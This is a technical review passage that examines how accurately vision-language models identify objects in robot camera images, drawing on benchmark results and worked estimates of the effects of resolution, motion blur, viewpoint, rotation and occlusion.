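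| Driving | 30.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Agriculture | 27.4% | 48.4% | 46.8% |
| Industry | 22.2% | 48.4% | 37.3% |
| All | 25.1% | 56.5% | 51.3% |

All 14 models that saw the pictures did better on home scenes than on industrial ones. The text-only model also scored 8.6 points higher on home questions, so those questions must be easier to guess, which could account for a good part of Gemini's 15-point difference. Xie and colleagues plausibly attribute the high home scores to good lighting, familiar scale and clear visual structure. The industrial questions also involve things like cables, gaskets and bins of mixed parts, which are probably rare in web photographs.

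All 14 models had their highest scores on the surgical images, even though few web photographs look like the view from a surgical robot. This is probably because some of the surgical questions are simple, such as whether the gripper is holding the thread. If so, the difficulty of the questions affected the scores more than the unfamiliarity of the images did.

These scores are too rough for small differences between models to mean much. The home and surgical questions number fewer than 100 each, and sampling error on the full set is four or five points either way. GPT-5 scores 48.1% in one published table and 55.5% in another, apparently for the same kind of run.

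### How many of the errors are misidentifications

Xie and colleagues divide the questions into 318 on perception, where GPT-5 scored 56.6%, and 156 on planning, where it scored 53.2%. The perception questions cover more than naming objects. One shows a cluttered bin and asks which object will come into view after the robot removes a roll of tape. The perception score therefore doesn't separately measure the kind of image reading that a task proposer needs.

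Their failure analysis comes closer to measuring how accurately models read images. They had two models write out their reasoning, used a third to suggest where it went wrong, and then checked and corrected those suggestions by hand. They counted a case as misidentification if the model got an object's identity, state or location wrong, so the category includes recognizing an object but getting its location wrong, as well as mistaking dish soap for lime juice.

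| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 36.5% | 48.5% |
| Misidentification, as a share of all 474 questions | 30.2% | 20.3% |
| Misidentification, as a share of wrong answers | about 48% | about 39% |

The last row is calculated from the other two and assumes that every misidentification led to a wrong answer. Some may not have, so misidentified objects explain at most about half of the small model's errors and two-fifths of the large model's. Most of the rest were errors of spatial reasoning or misunderstandings of the task.

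The large model made about 57 fewer errors than the small one, including about 47 fewer misidentifications. So about four-fifths of the improvement came from identifying objects better, while the number of spatial errors hardly changed. This is encouraging for anyone who mainly needs a model to name objects. But the two models belong to different generations, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

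In RoboVista, a model with 235 billion parameters misread an object's identity, state or location in one question out of five. RoboVista includes these questions because they correspond to real decisions, and many of the pictures show crowded bins or half-hidden parts. A kitchen counter with six things on it should produce fewer errors, but RoboVista gives no figure for the difference.

### Step-by-step answers and stated confidence

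Asking models to reason step by step lowered the accuracy of all 11 models that Xie and colleagues tested on RoboVista's perception questions. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, lost nearly 12 points, but GPT-5 lost 0.3, and for large recent models the effect on perception is too small to matter much. The proposed explanation is that long written reasoning draws a model's attention to the words and away from the image. On planning questions, six of the 11 models improved when asked to reason step by step.

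The results on robot-arm recordings were more mixed. Step-by-step prompting raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score from 71% to 91% on reachability but lowered it from 22% to 19% on direction.

A robot could tolerate a fair number of errors if the model's confidence showed which answers were likely to be wrong. Xie and colleagues tested this by asking eight open models for a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. They computed the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, the calibration error for those answers is zero.

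The eight models had calibration errors of 37 to 51 points. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 47.3% of the time and had a calibration error of 47.2 points, about what would result from giving nearly every answer 95% confidence. Adding a worked example to the prompt increased the calibration error for all eight, and accuracy also fell.

These figures come from hard questions, where overconfidence can be greatest. The same models would probably look better calibrated on easier questions such as "is there a mug?" because they would be right more often. But a rule that discards any reading with a stated confidence below 90% would probably discard very little on its own.

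### Whether the scores predict what a robot does

Xie and colleagues also tried several of the models on a two-armed robot. Each model received pictures from an overhead camera and two wrist cameras, estimated the distance between the gripper tips, and gave a series of moves to bring them together. The grippers started 10 to 40 cm apart. Models with higher RoboVista scores tended to get closer to the target and estimate the distance more accurately. The score had a correlation of −0.78 with final position error and −0.70 with error in the distance estimate, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

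This is useful evidence that RoboVista measures spatial judgement. The task involves no object naming, so it doesn't show that a model with a high score will hallucinate fewer objects or miss fewer.

In a second trial, three models guided a person through tying a surgical knot on a practice wound. All three got stuck after 2 of the 16 stages, at a question that required pointing to an exact spot. When a human could step in up to three times, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached stage 15, and GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached stage 9.

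### Seeing the sofa and failing to reach it

Few scores on robot-like images are available for models released in 2026, and most measure spatial or physical judgement. *ABot-ER* (2026), for example, includes results on ERQA, Google DeepMind's test of embodied reasoning. Nine small models built for robots scored between 35% and 46%, and the ABot-ER model scored 47%. Some of the nine models' scores come from an August 2026 leaderboard. These are overall scores, so they don't show how well the models named objects.

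The best evidence on leading models comes from *HumanCLAW*, by Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026). They gave nine VLMs control of a simulated human body in 41 virtual houses. At each step, the model received one picture from the body's point of view and chose a simple movement, such as a turn or a short walk. The software kept the body balanced, so a model could not fail by falling over. The task was to find a given object, go to it, and sit on it if it was a bed, couch or toilet.

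| Model | Found the target | Reached it | Sat on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3.1 | 64.9% | 42.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 51.0% | 20.9% | 0.2% |
| Claude-4.8 | 32.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |

An episode counts as a find when the target covers at least 100 pixels of the 512 by 512 picture and the model mentions seeing it. A low score in that column does not necessarily mean poor recognition, because a model that never enters the right room never sees the target. Siyao and colleagues compared how often the strongest model reported the target with how often the target was in view, and the two rates were within 5 percentage points. They conclude that the models fail because they lose track of where their body is, whether they have arrived and whether they have bumped into something, rather than because they can't recognize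 the target.

That is a strong argument against blaming the camera for every low score, and it covers a model from 2026, but it has limits. The simulated pictures have no motion blur or sensor noise. The six targets (chair, bed, couch, potted plant, toilet and television) are all large, familiar objects from COCO's 80 categories, while a robot that tidies kitchens has more need to recognize small things such as sponges. An episode also lasts dozens of steps, so a model can miss the couch several times and still get credit for noticing it once, whereas a task proposer that works from a single picture has only one chance to notice an object. Finally, two rates can match even if the model sometimes misses the target and sometimes reports one that isn't there.

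Real robot images show a similar gap between finding something and judging it. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (Rudas and Kuzmenko, 2026) tested three small open models on 1,243 images from a mobile robot moving among people. The models rated the danger of a collision or discomfort on a four-level scale. Before any extra training, they were right 28% to 30% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers. Two recognised fewer than 3% of the high-danger scenes, while the third, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, recognised 40%. With some training and a longer prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-3B recognised 79%, but it raised so many false alarms that the researchers do not consider it proven as a safety system.

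The models also had to draw a box around the person. Qwen's box overlapped reasonably well with the correct one in just over half of the images. In high-danger scenes, the overlap was about the same whether Qwen rated the danger correctly (0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1) or not (0.46), so its rating errors probably came from misjudging distance. Rudas and Kuzmenko instead take these numbers as a warning that a correct danger rating doesn't prove the model had located the right person. The models tested have 2 to 4 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to what the leading ones can do. People also assigned the danger levels by eye, without measured distances.

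In *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, a survey of work up to July 2026, Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026) conclude that current models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions or intentions. They also describe first-person video models that change their answer when a tester swaps a single noun, so object identification may still be unreliable.

### The missing comparison

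Nearly all of these tests have both harder images and harder questions. Separating the two effects would require asking the same model the same question about objects in web photographs and in robot frames, then grading both sets of answers against equally careful labels. No published study appears to have done this. ObjectNet came close with phone pictures, but it tested image classifiers that are now obsolete.

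The nearest design for current VLMs is probably *CRAG-MM*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025). It combines 6,248 pictures from smart glasses with 1,695 ordinary public images, and labels each one as normal, dark, blurred, cut off, partly hidden or rotated. Most of its questions need outside knowledge, such as the online price of a sofa, and only 462 of the 6,462 single questions can be answered from the picture alone. The two groups of pictures also show different things, because for part of the collection the team searched the web only when nobody could photograph the object with the glasses. A difference in score between the groups would therefore reflect both the camera and the subject of the pictures.

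Hallucination rates depend on what the images show, even among photographs. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its COCO experiments on 5,000 images from Objects365, another labelled collection, and finds that the models tend to hallucinate more on them. A higher rate on robot frames therefore does not by itself show that the robot's camera is the cause.

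Existing scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, allow only a crude comparison between web photographs and first-person video. On web photographs it named objects with 89% to 98% precision and 76% to 88% recall, depending on the prompt. On first-person video it answered 72% to 74% of object questions correctly. These figures suggest some loss of accuracy, but the scoring methods differ, and the video questions included deliberate traps and objects that appeared only briefly. The loss due to the first-person view itself could be anywhere from very small to perhaps 15 points.

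*DarkQA* (2025) tests the effect of lighting by artificially darkening first-person indoor images in measured steps and asking the same questions at each level. Because only the lighting changes, any fall in accuracy must come from the darkening, although artificial darkness may not match what a real camera records in a dim room. OpenEQA and similar tests can't isolate the effect of darkness, because their dark scenes also differ from the bright ones in what they show.

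## Errors from low resolution and motion blur

A vision-language model can misread a mug, even when the question is easy, because the camera recorded too little detail. Anyone who knows the camera's field of view and exposure time can estimate how large and sharp the mug will appear in the image without running a model. It is harder to predict how the model will interpret a small or blurred mug, and most of the evidence comes from tests on other kinds of images.

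### How many pixels an object covers

For an ordinary lens, without strong fisheye distortion:

size in pixels = f × width ÷ distance

Width and distance are in the same unit. The focal length f, in pixels, describes how much the lens magnifies. Calibration software outputs it, or it can be calculated from the horizontal field of view: f = (frame width ÷ 2) ÷ tan(field of view ÷ 2).

For a frame 640 pixels wide with a 70-degree horizontal field of view, the focal length f is half the width divided by the tangent of 35 degrees, 320 ÷ 0.70, or about 457 pixels. An 8 cm mug 1.5 m away therefore spans 457 × 0.08 ÷ 1.5, or about 24 pixels. A 2 cm bottle cap at the same distance spans about six.

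### What resizing does to the mug

The VLM's software usually resizes the picture before the image encoder processes it. Designs differ:

- *Fixed size.* The software shrinks or stretches every picture to the same dimensions. LLaVA-1.5 uses 336 by 336 pixels and Google's Gemma 3 uses 896 by 896. The robot policy that Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *StableVLA* has an encoder that takes 224 by 224.
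- *Tiling.* The software cuts a large picture into tiles, encodes each tile at the encoder's full input size, and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture for context. InternVL models use tiles of 448 by 448. An object on a boundary ends up split between two tiles.
- *Native resolution.* The encoder accepts pictures of many sizes, and a larger picture produces more image tokens. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL work this way.

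Many encoders start by dividing the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Shrinking the 640-pixel frame to a width of 224 leaves the mug under 9 pixels wide, less than one patch. The table gives the width of the same mug for two cameras with the same field of view:

| Preparation | 640-pixel camera | 1,920-pixel camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shrink to 224 pixels wide | 8.5 pixels | 8.5 pixels |
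| Shrink to 448 pixels wide | 17 pixels | 17 pixels |
| Keep the original size | 24 pixels | 73 pixels |

If the software shrinks every image to a fixed size, a camera with more pixels barely helps, but moving closer or fitting a lens with a narrower field of view does help. Processing images at native resolution keeps the extra detail but takes more computation. At 28 by 28 pixels per token, a 640 by 480 frame becomes about 390 tokens and a 1,920 by 1,080 frame about 2,700. Many programs cap the number of tokens and shrink any image that exceeds the cap.

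A model's name isn't enough to tell which method is used. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) build a navigation model on InternVL-3.5, a family that normally tiles, but resize its frames to 448 by 448. With a closed model, a quick check is to send the same frame at two sizes and compare the input token counts. If the counts match, the software is probably shrinking both images to the same size.

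### How far movement smears an object

A camera collects light for the length of its exposure, and anything that moves across the picture in that time leaves a smear. If the camera moves sideways:

blur in pixels = f × speed × exposure ÷ distance

A wrist camera with the same f, moving at 0.5 m/s with a 20-millisecond exposure and 25 cm from the mug, produces a smear of about 18 pixels. The mug is 146 pixels wide at that distance, so the smear is an eighth of its width. This ratio is the same at any distance, because the camera travels 1 cm during the exposure and the mug is 8 cm wide. The mug's outline should survive this blur, but lettering with strokes a millimetre or two wide will not, and the label may be all that distinguishes dish soap from lime juice.

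Blur from turning the camera, by contrast, does not depend on the object's distance. Near the middle of the frame, it equals f × turning speed (in radians per second) × exposure. At 90 degrees per second (1.57 radians per second) and a 20-millisecond exposure, the blur is about 14 pixels, more than half the width of the 24-pixel mug across the room. Keeping it to 2 pixels at this turning speed would take an exposure under 3 milliseconds.

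When the camera moves straight ahead, the picture expands from its centre and the blur grows towards the edges. A camera moving at 0.5 m/s towards an object 25 cm away covers 4% of that distance during a 20-millisecond exposure. A point at the left or right edge of the image, 320 pixels from the centre, moves about 13 pixels in that time, while the centre stays sharp.

Many inexpensive cameras also have a *rolling shutter*, which records the picture row by row. If the camera takes 15 milliseconds to record all the rows while turning at 90 degrees per second, the bottom row is about 11 pixels out of line with the top one, and vertical edges lean by a little over one degree. This probably matters much less than blur for naming objects, but it could make precise position measurements less accurate.

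Dim light makes all the blur figures worse. With half the light, a camera needs twice the exposure time for an equally bright picture, which doubles the smear. Amplifying the signal instead adds noise. Automatic exposure adjusts this balance without operator input, so a robot that reads labels well at noon may fail to read them in the evening while moving at the same speed.

### How small is too small

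*LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 versions of CLIP and similar models on images from 15 datasets, shrunk to 128, 64, 32 and 16 pixels square and then enlarged to each model's normal input size. Accuracy started to drop at resolutions below 64 pixels square.

If 64 pixels is a rough target for a robot, the 640-pixel camera would have to be within 57 cm of the mug, or the 1,920-pixel camera within 1.7 m if the software keeps the detail. The target is cautious because the 64 pixels covered the whole picture, so the object itself was often smaller. But it is also too generous, because the picture was enlarged to fill the encoder's entire input, while a mug in the corner of a kitchen frame is not enlarged unless something crops the frame around it.

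The errors tended to be plausible, such as confusing a vulture with a bald eagle or a bubble with a balloon. This is a problem for a robot because later steps are unlikely to catch such errors.

Larger models performed better on tiny pictures, but models with a larger standard input size performed worse, probably because the software had to stretch the 16-pixel pictures further. This result isn't evidence against using high-resolution input for frames that already contain fine detail.

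Scores for "accuracy retained" can overstate how well a model handles low resolution. One model in the test named 2.7% of aircraft types correctly at full resolution and 1% at 16 pixels, which is what guessing would give. It still retained 37% of its accuracy, one of the higher scores. Pathak and colleagues designed a corrected score that falls to zero in such cases.

### VLMs on damaged pictures

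CLIP picks labels, whereas a robot's VLM answers questions. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, give the most direct evidence on VLMs. They took nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, damaged the same pictures in 133 ways, and repeated the same multiple-choice questions each time. Any change in score therefore comes from the picture. On 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, the models got 85% to 91% right with clean pictures. The strongest settings of four kinds of damage cost this many percentage points:

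| Damage | Qwen3-VL | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 | InternVL3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shrinking to 15% of original size | 4.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Coarse pixelation | 6.1 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Blur from forward movement ("zoom blur") | 10.9 | 9.7 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Noise like that of a dim scene | 5.1 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 12.4 |

These losses look small for such heavy damage, and they probably understate what a robot would lose. Shrinking to 15% would leave the 24-pixel mug less than 4 pixels wide, and no model could name it. MMBench evidently has few questions that depend on objects of that size. The models also got roughly 40% right with no picture, so only about 47 points of their score depended on vision. Shrinking removed between a tenth and a fifth of those points.

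Motion blur lowered the InternVL3.5 models' scores by 0.7 points with a 5-pixel smear, 3.1 with 9 pixels and 7.3 with 15. The 18-pixel smear in the wrist-camera example is slightly longer than the longest of these. The harm depends on the object's size relative to the smear, so the 7.3-point loss is a poor guide to results from a wrist camera close to a mug, and an even poorer guide to results from a turning robot looking across a room. The loss from blur also differed widely between the two collections of phone pictures taken by blind and low-vision people.

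The zoom-blur setting in the table corresponds to covering about 10% of the distance during one exposure. The 4% in the worked example lies between the low and middle settings, which lowered the Qwen models' scores by 0.6 and 4.7 points.

JPEG compression, which robots often use to send pictures over a wireless link, barely lowered scores. Even at quality 20 out of 100, where the damage is easy to see, the Qwen models lost 0.3 points and the InternVL models lost 0.6. Accuracy on small print may fall more than these averages suggest. Slanting the image by 5 degrees, several times the slant in the rolling-shutter example, lowered no model's score by more than 3 points.

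The effect of darkness is less clear. The paper reports that cutting brightness to a tenth lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, but it also reports a 4.0-point drop for the Qwen models, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

Enlarging pictures to six times their size lowered scores the most, by 26 to 34 points. Enlarging removes no detail, so the cause must be either how the models process huge, smooth pictures or how the test prepared them. Saxena and colleagues suggest that interpolation (filling in new pixels between the old ones) disturbs the patterns that the encoder expects within each patch, but they did not test this separately. A mild frosted-glass effect that a person would hardly mind lowered scores by 8 points, more than stronger versions did, so engineers can't reliably judge by eye whether a frame is good enough for the model.

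It is unclear whether native resolution or tiling protects against blur. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that Qwen2.5-VL's flexible input size may partly compensate for blur, while an encoder with a fixed input size loses fine detail more readily. The paper notes that the models also differ in size and numerical precision.

### Robots that act on blurred pictures

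The effects on complete robot systems are much larger. Wang and colleagues tested two navigation models in simulated buildings. Each model receives an instruction and a stream of first-person pictures, then chooses whether to move forward, turn or stop. When the pictures were blurred but the routes and instructions stayed the same, StreamVLN's success rate fell from 57.0% to 35.3%. For JanusVLN, a score that combines success with the directness of the route fell from 56.8% to 4.2%. Making the pictures 80% darker lowered each model's success rate by only about 4 percentage points. The blur was deliberately severe, as a stress test, and was not meant to match what a robot normally records.

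JanusVLN is built on Qwen2.5-VL, so its collapse is some evidence against the idea that flexible input size protects against blur. However, the two navigation models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

These success rates are only indirect evidence about recognition. A robot that stops in the wrong place may have named every object on the way correctly but misjudged how far it had moved. Errors also add up along a route. If a route takes 20 decisions and all of them must be right, 97.2% accuracy per decision gives a success rate of 57%, and 94.9% gives 35%. StreamVLN's large drop could therefore come from losing little more than two points of accuracy per decision.

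Wang and colleagues report that their model, StereoNav, lost only 8.2% of its success rate under blur. Its two cameras may help, but its software also marks the goal with a red dot on each image, so the robot has less need to read the scene.

Robot arms fail under blur as well. Fu and colleagues tested five robot policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, with each kind of damage at levels 3 to 5 on a five-level scale. These are the success rates on the group of tasks that depends most on identifying the right object:

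| Policy | Clean | Motion blur, level 3 | Motion blur, level 5 | Pixelation, level 5 | JPEG, level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StableVLA | 98.8% | 98.2% | 27.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| OpenPi-0.5 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 34.8% | 88.0% | 99.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4% | 57.4% | 3.8% | 64.2% | 91.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.8% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 80.0% | 98.8% |
| OpenVLA | 69.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.8% |

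No policy succeeded in more than 35% of episodes under the strongest motion blur, which reduced success far more than the strongest pixelation did for four of the five policies. In the level-3 column, VLA-Adapter succeeded in 11.6% of episodes and StableVLA in 98.2%. StableVLA is VLA-Adapter with a different network connecting the image encoder to the language model, retrained on the same undamaged data. The level-3 pictures therefore still contained enough information for the tasks, but VLA-Adapter could not use it.

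If blur mainly made objects hard to tell apart, it should harm tasks that depend on identifying objects more than tasks that depend on position. VLA-Adapter fits this pattern, with a success rate at level 3 of 88.0% on the position tasks and 11.6% on the object tasks. OpenPi-0.5 shows the reverse, with 81.6% on the position tasks and 96.2% on the object tasks. The effect of JPEG compression also depended heavily on the policy. Under the strongest compression, which was much heavier than in the VLM test, OpenVLA almost always failed, but the other four policies still succeeded in more than 91% of episodes. The images evidently still showed the objects well enough for those policies to act on, so OpenVLA's failure is weak evidence that a VLM would misread them.

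Fu and colleagues also tested three policies on a real two-armed robot with artificial out-of-focus blur. In picking and placing, the blur lowered OpenPi-0.5's success rate from 100% to about 83%, VLA-Adapter's from 80% to 40% and StableVLA's from 80% to 70%. Smearing oil on the lens lowered success rates by 10 to 30 points. Each setting had only ten trials, so one extra failure changes a success rate by 10 points.

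In all these blur tests, software added the blur. *E-VLA* (Zhai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a real wrist camera with a frame only 346 pixels wide and a field of view above 100 degrees, so an object 3 cm wide at a distance of 25 cm spans fewer than 18 pixels. In good light, a policy trained on the task still scored 100% at picking up an object and placing it in a cup, with half credit given for a pick alone.

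They then changed the light and the exposure. With a 10-millisecond exposure, the score fell from 100% at 75 lux to 80% at 40, 35% at 30 and 0% at 25. In the blur test, they lengthened the exposure as they dimmed the light. The score was 100% at 100 milliseconds, 40% at 300 and 0% at 1,000. The arm paused between bursts of movement while the policy computed its next moves, so it may have been nearly still when the camera took the pictures the policy used.

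The lux figures apply only to this camera, which produced rather dark pictures even at 200 lux. At 40 lux, a policy trained only in bright light scored 30%, while the one also trained in dim light scored 80%. Most of the loss at 40 lux therefore came from unfamiliarity with dim pictures, which were still usable.

### Confident guesses

A robot could cope with blurred frames if the model flagged the ones it couldn't read, but the nearest evidence is discouraging. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 VLMs on 849 multiple-choice questions, using clean pictures and pictures with 19 kinds of damage. It measured confidence by the probability each model gave to every option, rather than by asking the model. Blur did the most harm to answers that had been right on the clean picture.

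Across all the kinds of damage, 23% of the right answers became wrong. This figure overstates the rate for ordinary pictures, because the researchers chose questions whose answers tend to change under damage. The model's confidence in the new answers is more informative. The researchers measured the gap between the model's top probability and the truth, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. When a right answer turned wrong, this gap grew by 0.68 on average. The increase equals the probability on the wrong answer minus the model's doubt about its earlier right answer, so the wrong answers must have had an average probability of at least 68%.

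Uncertainty rose in these cases, but only by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some answers became wrong and more certain. Of the answers that had been wrong on the clean picture, 10% became right on the damaged one, often with weak support, so these corrections look more like luck than better perception. Extra reasoning doesn't seem to make up for missing detail. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, the versions of Qwen3-VL trained to reason at length lost about as much accuracy on damaged pictures as the versions that answer immediately.

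A model would probably identify a yellow smear beside a sink as a sponge and usually be right. These tests can't show how often a model would decline to answer instead, because all of them made the model choose from a list, and Saxena and colleagues told it to reply with a single letter. They also covered only open models, most of them small, so the leading models of late 2026 may be better at recognising when an image is too poor to read.

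## Errors from unusual angles, occlusion and clutter

A vision-language model can misread a mug even in a sharp, high-resolution image if the camera points straight down at the mug, a kettle covers most of it, or thirty other objects surround it. These conditions usually occur together in a real kitchen, so the most useful experiments vary one at a time.

### Objects seen from above or near the floor

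A mug looks like a cylinder with a handle from the side, but from directly above it looks like a ring with a stub, and jars, bowls and rolls of tape also look like rings. A camera near the floor shows the undersides of tables, and a counter's front edge hides most of what stands on the counter. People rarely post pictures taken from these angles, so VLMs have had few examples to learn from.

*Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), a study of nine vision models including CLIP, distinguishes two kinds of bad view. An uncommon view, such as a cushion at an odd angle, still contains enough information to identify the object. An accidental view lacks that information, as when a painting seen edge-on appears as a thin strip, and no model can name the object until the camera moves.

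*Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (2023) tested CLIP on 144 views of each object in a collection of 3D models and found that accuracy varied greatly from view to view. *Omniview-Tuning* (2024) reports that CLIP-type models handle two-dimensional changes, such as a different drawing style, well but do clearly worse with three-dimensional changes in viewpoint. The tests for these two kinds of change use different images, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

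In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues rendered 51 kinds of object upright and turned, with no background, and asked people and models to choose between two names for each. Only the pose differed, so any loss of accuracy must come from the pose. With turned objects, people got 98.9% right, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7%, and the best of five image classifiers got 70.1%, where guessing would get 50%. The GPT-4 and Claude models of the time did significantly worse on turned objects than on upright ones.

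The test exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the researchers chose 45 of the 96 turned pictures that another classifier, EfficientNet, had got wrong, and used its wrong guess as the second option. In earlier work, EfficientNet failed on only 14.5% of random poses. But the test is also easier than a robot's task, since a robot has to name an object without two options to choose from. The Gemini result shows that a VLM could already handle turned objects in 2024, so a buyer should test for this weakness instead of assuming it.

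### What V2R-Bench adds

*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 VLMs on V2R-Bench, which varies an object's position, size, orientation and background. The objects in the naming task are eight kinds of animal, a car and a plane. GPT-4o named the object correctly in 27% to 32% of pictures, depending on which factor varied, and most of the open models scored below 10% when orientation varied.

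These scores are so low that orientation is unlikely to be the main reason. Some objects were only a twentieth as wide as the picture, and the scores are averages over all versions, so they don't show how much turning an object reduces accuracy. The benchmark's separate robustness score doesn't help much either, because consistent answers score well even when they are wrong. Phi-3-Vision scored 100 for robustness but named only 1.8% of the objects correctly across orientations. So V2R-Bench is weak evidence about angles, although its examples of models guessing from the background are informative.

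Fan and colleagues also looked for the stage at which models lose information about the object. They trained a simple classifier to identify the object from the model's internal activations before and after the network that connects the image encoder to the language model. For LLaVA-1.5, the classifier's accuracy fell from 44% to 3%. For Qwen2-VL, whose encoder was trained together with the language model, it rose from 45% to 66%. Some older VLMs may therefore misname objects that their encoders had represented fairly well.

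### Pictures turned on their side

A camera on a moving arm can also roll, which turns the whole picture. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, rotated photographs by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees anticlockwise and asked models which rotation they saw. These are the results on the 50 photographs that people also judged:

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
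| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |

GPT-5 averages 50% on pictures rotated 90 or 270 degrees, as would a model that could tell a picture was on its side but had to guess which way. Further training of an open model didn't fix this. Whenever its accuracy at one angle rose, its accuracy at the other fell.

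RotBench doesn't measure whether models can name objects. A model may recognise a bottle in a sideways picture and still be wrong about whether the bottle is standing up or what is to its left. A task proposer could then suggest standing up a bottle that is already upright.

Niu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on pictures rotated 270 degrees from 21% to 86% by combining several answers. They rotated each picture by four further amounts, asked GPT-4o how far each version was rotated, subtracted the added rotation from each answer and took a majority vote. A robot arm seldom needs this because its joint angles show how the camera is rotated, so software can rotate the frame before the VLM processes it. The researchers left out pictures whose rotation people couldn't judge, such as a plain tabletop seen from above, which is a common view for a wrist camera.

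### Why robot policies fail when the camera moves

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) appears to provide much stronger evidence that camera angles matter. It tested ten robot policies trained on the simulated LIBERO tabletop tasks, changing one condition at a time. Moving the external camera lowered success rates by 19 to 91 percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 59.7%, and π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8%. New background textures lowered the same two policies' success rates by only 5 and 16 points.

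These policies output movements, though, and several results suggest that their failures have little to do with naming objects. On tasks that depend on choosing the right object, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When it was told to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and policies tended to carry on with the original task. Some policies ignored extra objects on the table but failed when the target was in a new place. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised positions.

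In *HOMEWARD*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that after a camera shift, the policy's first planned motion pointed within 1 to 4 degrees of the right direction, but its length was off by 17% to 28%. They used exact depth data from the simulator to redraw each frame as the original camera would have shown it. On one set of tasks with the largest shifts, this raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 35.5% to 82.9%. The images from the shifted camera must therefore have contained most of the information the policy needed.

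*AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving a wrist camera by 3 cm can halve a policy's success rate. But a mug looks almost the same from 3 cm to one side, so a VLM is very unlikely to start calling it something else. A policy's failure after a small camera shift is therefore weak evidence of how accurately a VLM reads scenes from that camera.

### How a model fills in a hidden part

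Suppose a curved white shape that could be a mug handle is visible at the edge of a kettle. The image tokens for that spot encode a bit of white curve, while the surrounding tokens encode a kettle, a counter and a toaster. "Mug" is the most likely word for that combination, so the model answers "mug". If there is a mug behind the kettle, the model has got a hard case right. If the shape is the handle of a measuring jug, the model has misidentified the object, and if it is part of the kettle, the model has hallucinated a mug. The answer is the same in all three cases and doesn't show how much the model inferred.

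V2R-Bench shows this kind of guess even when nothing covers the object. A model shown a fish against a blue sky described a flying bird. In another example, some characters in the words "public private" had been replaced, and the model gave the normal spelling. In a kitchen, the same tendency usually helps because most things near a kettle belong there, but it does harm when someone has left medicine among the spices.

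On the phone pictures taken by blind and low-vision people, CLIP scores 9 to 14 points lower when objects are partly hidden. *CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which VLMs classified single, partly hidden objects with high accuracy. Its own test is harder because its questions are about completely hidden objects.

They took 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as bread rolls on a tray, and drew a black box over part of each one. The model had to count all the objects, assuming that the pattern continued behind the box. Each picture also exists without the box, so the difference in score comes from the occlusion. The error for one picture is:

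error = 100 × |true count − model's count| ÷ (true count + model's count)

GPT-4o counted 23 bottle caps in a picture with 19, which gives 4 ÷ 42, or an error of 9.5%. The average errors were:

| | Without the box | With the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0% | 29.3% |
| Molmo | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| InternVL2 | 26.2% | 32.9% |

People had an error of 3.8% on a sample of the pictures with the box. The box clearly increased the error for three of the models, but more than three-quarters of the average error was present without it and came from ordinary counting.

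In another experiment, Pothiraj and colleagues gave three of the models the coordinates of the visible objects as text, which lowered the average error with the box from 25.7% to 17.3%. Adding the coordinates of the hidden objects lowered it to 10.0%. So the models lost about as much accuracy on the visible objects as on the hidden ones.

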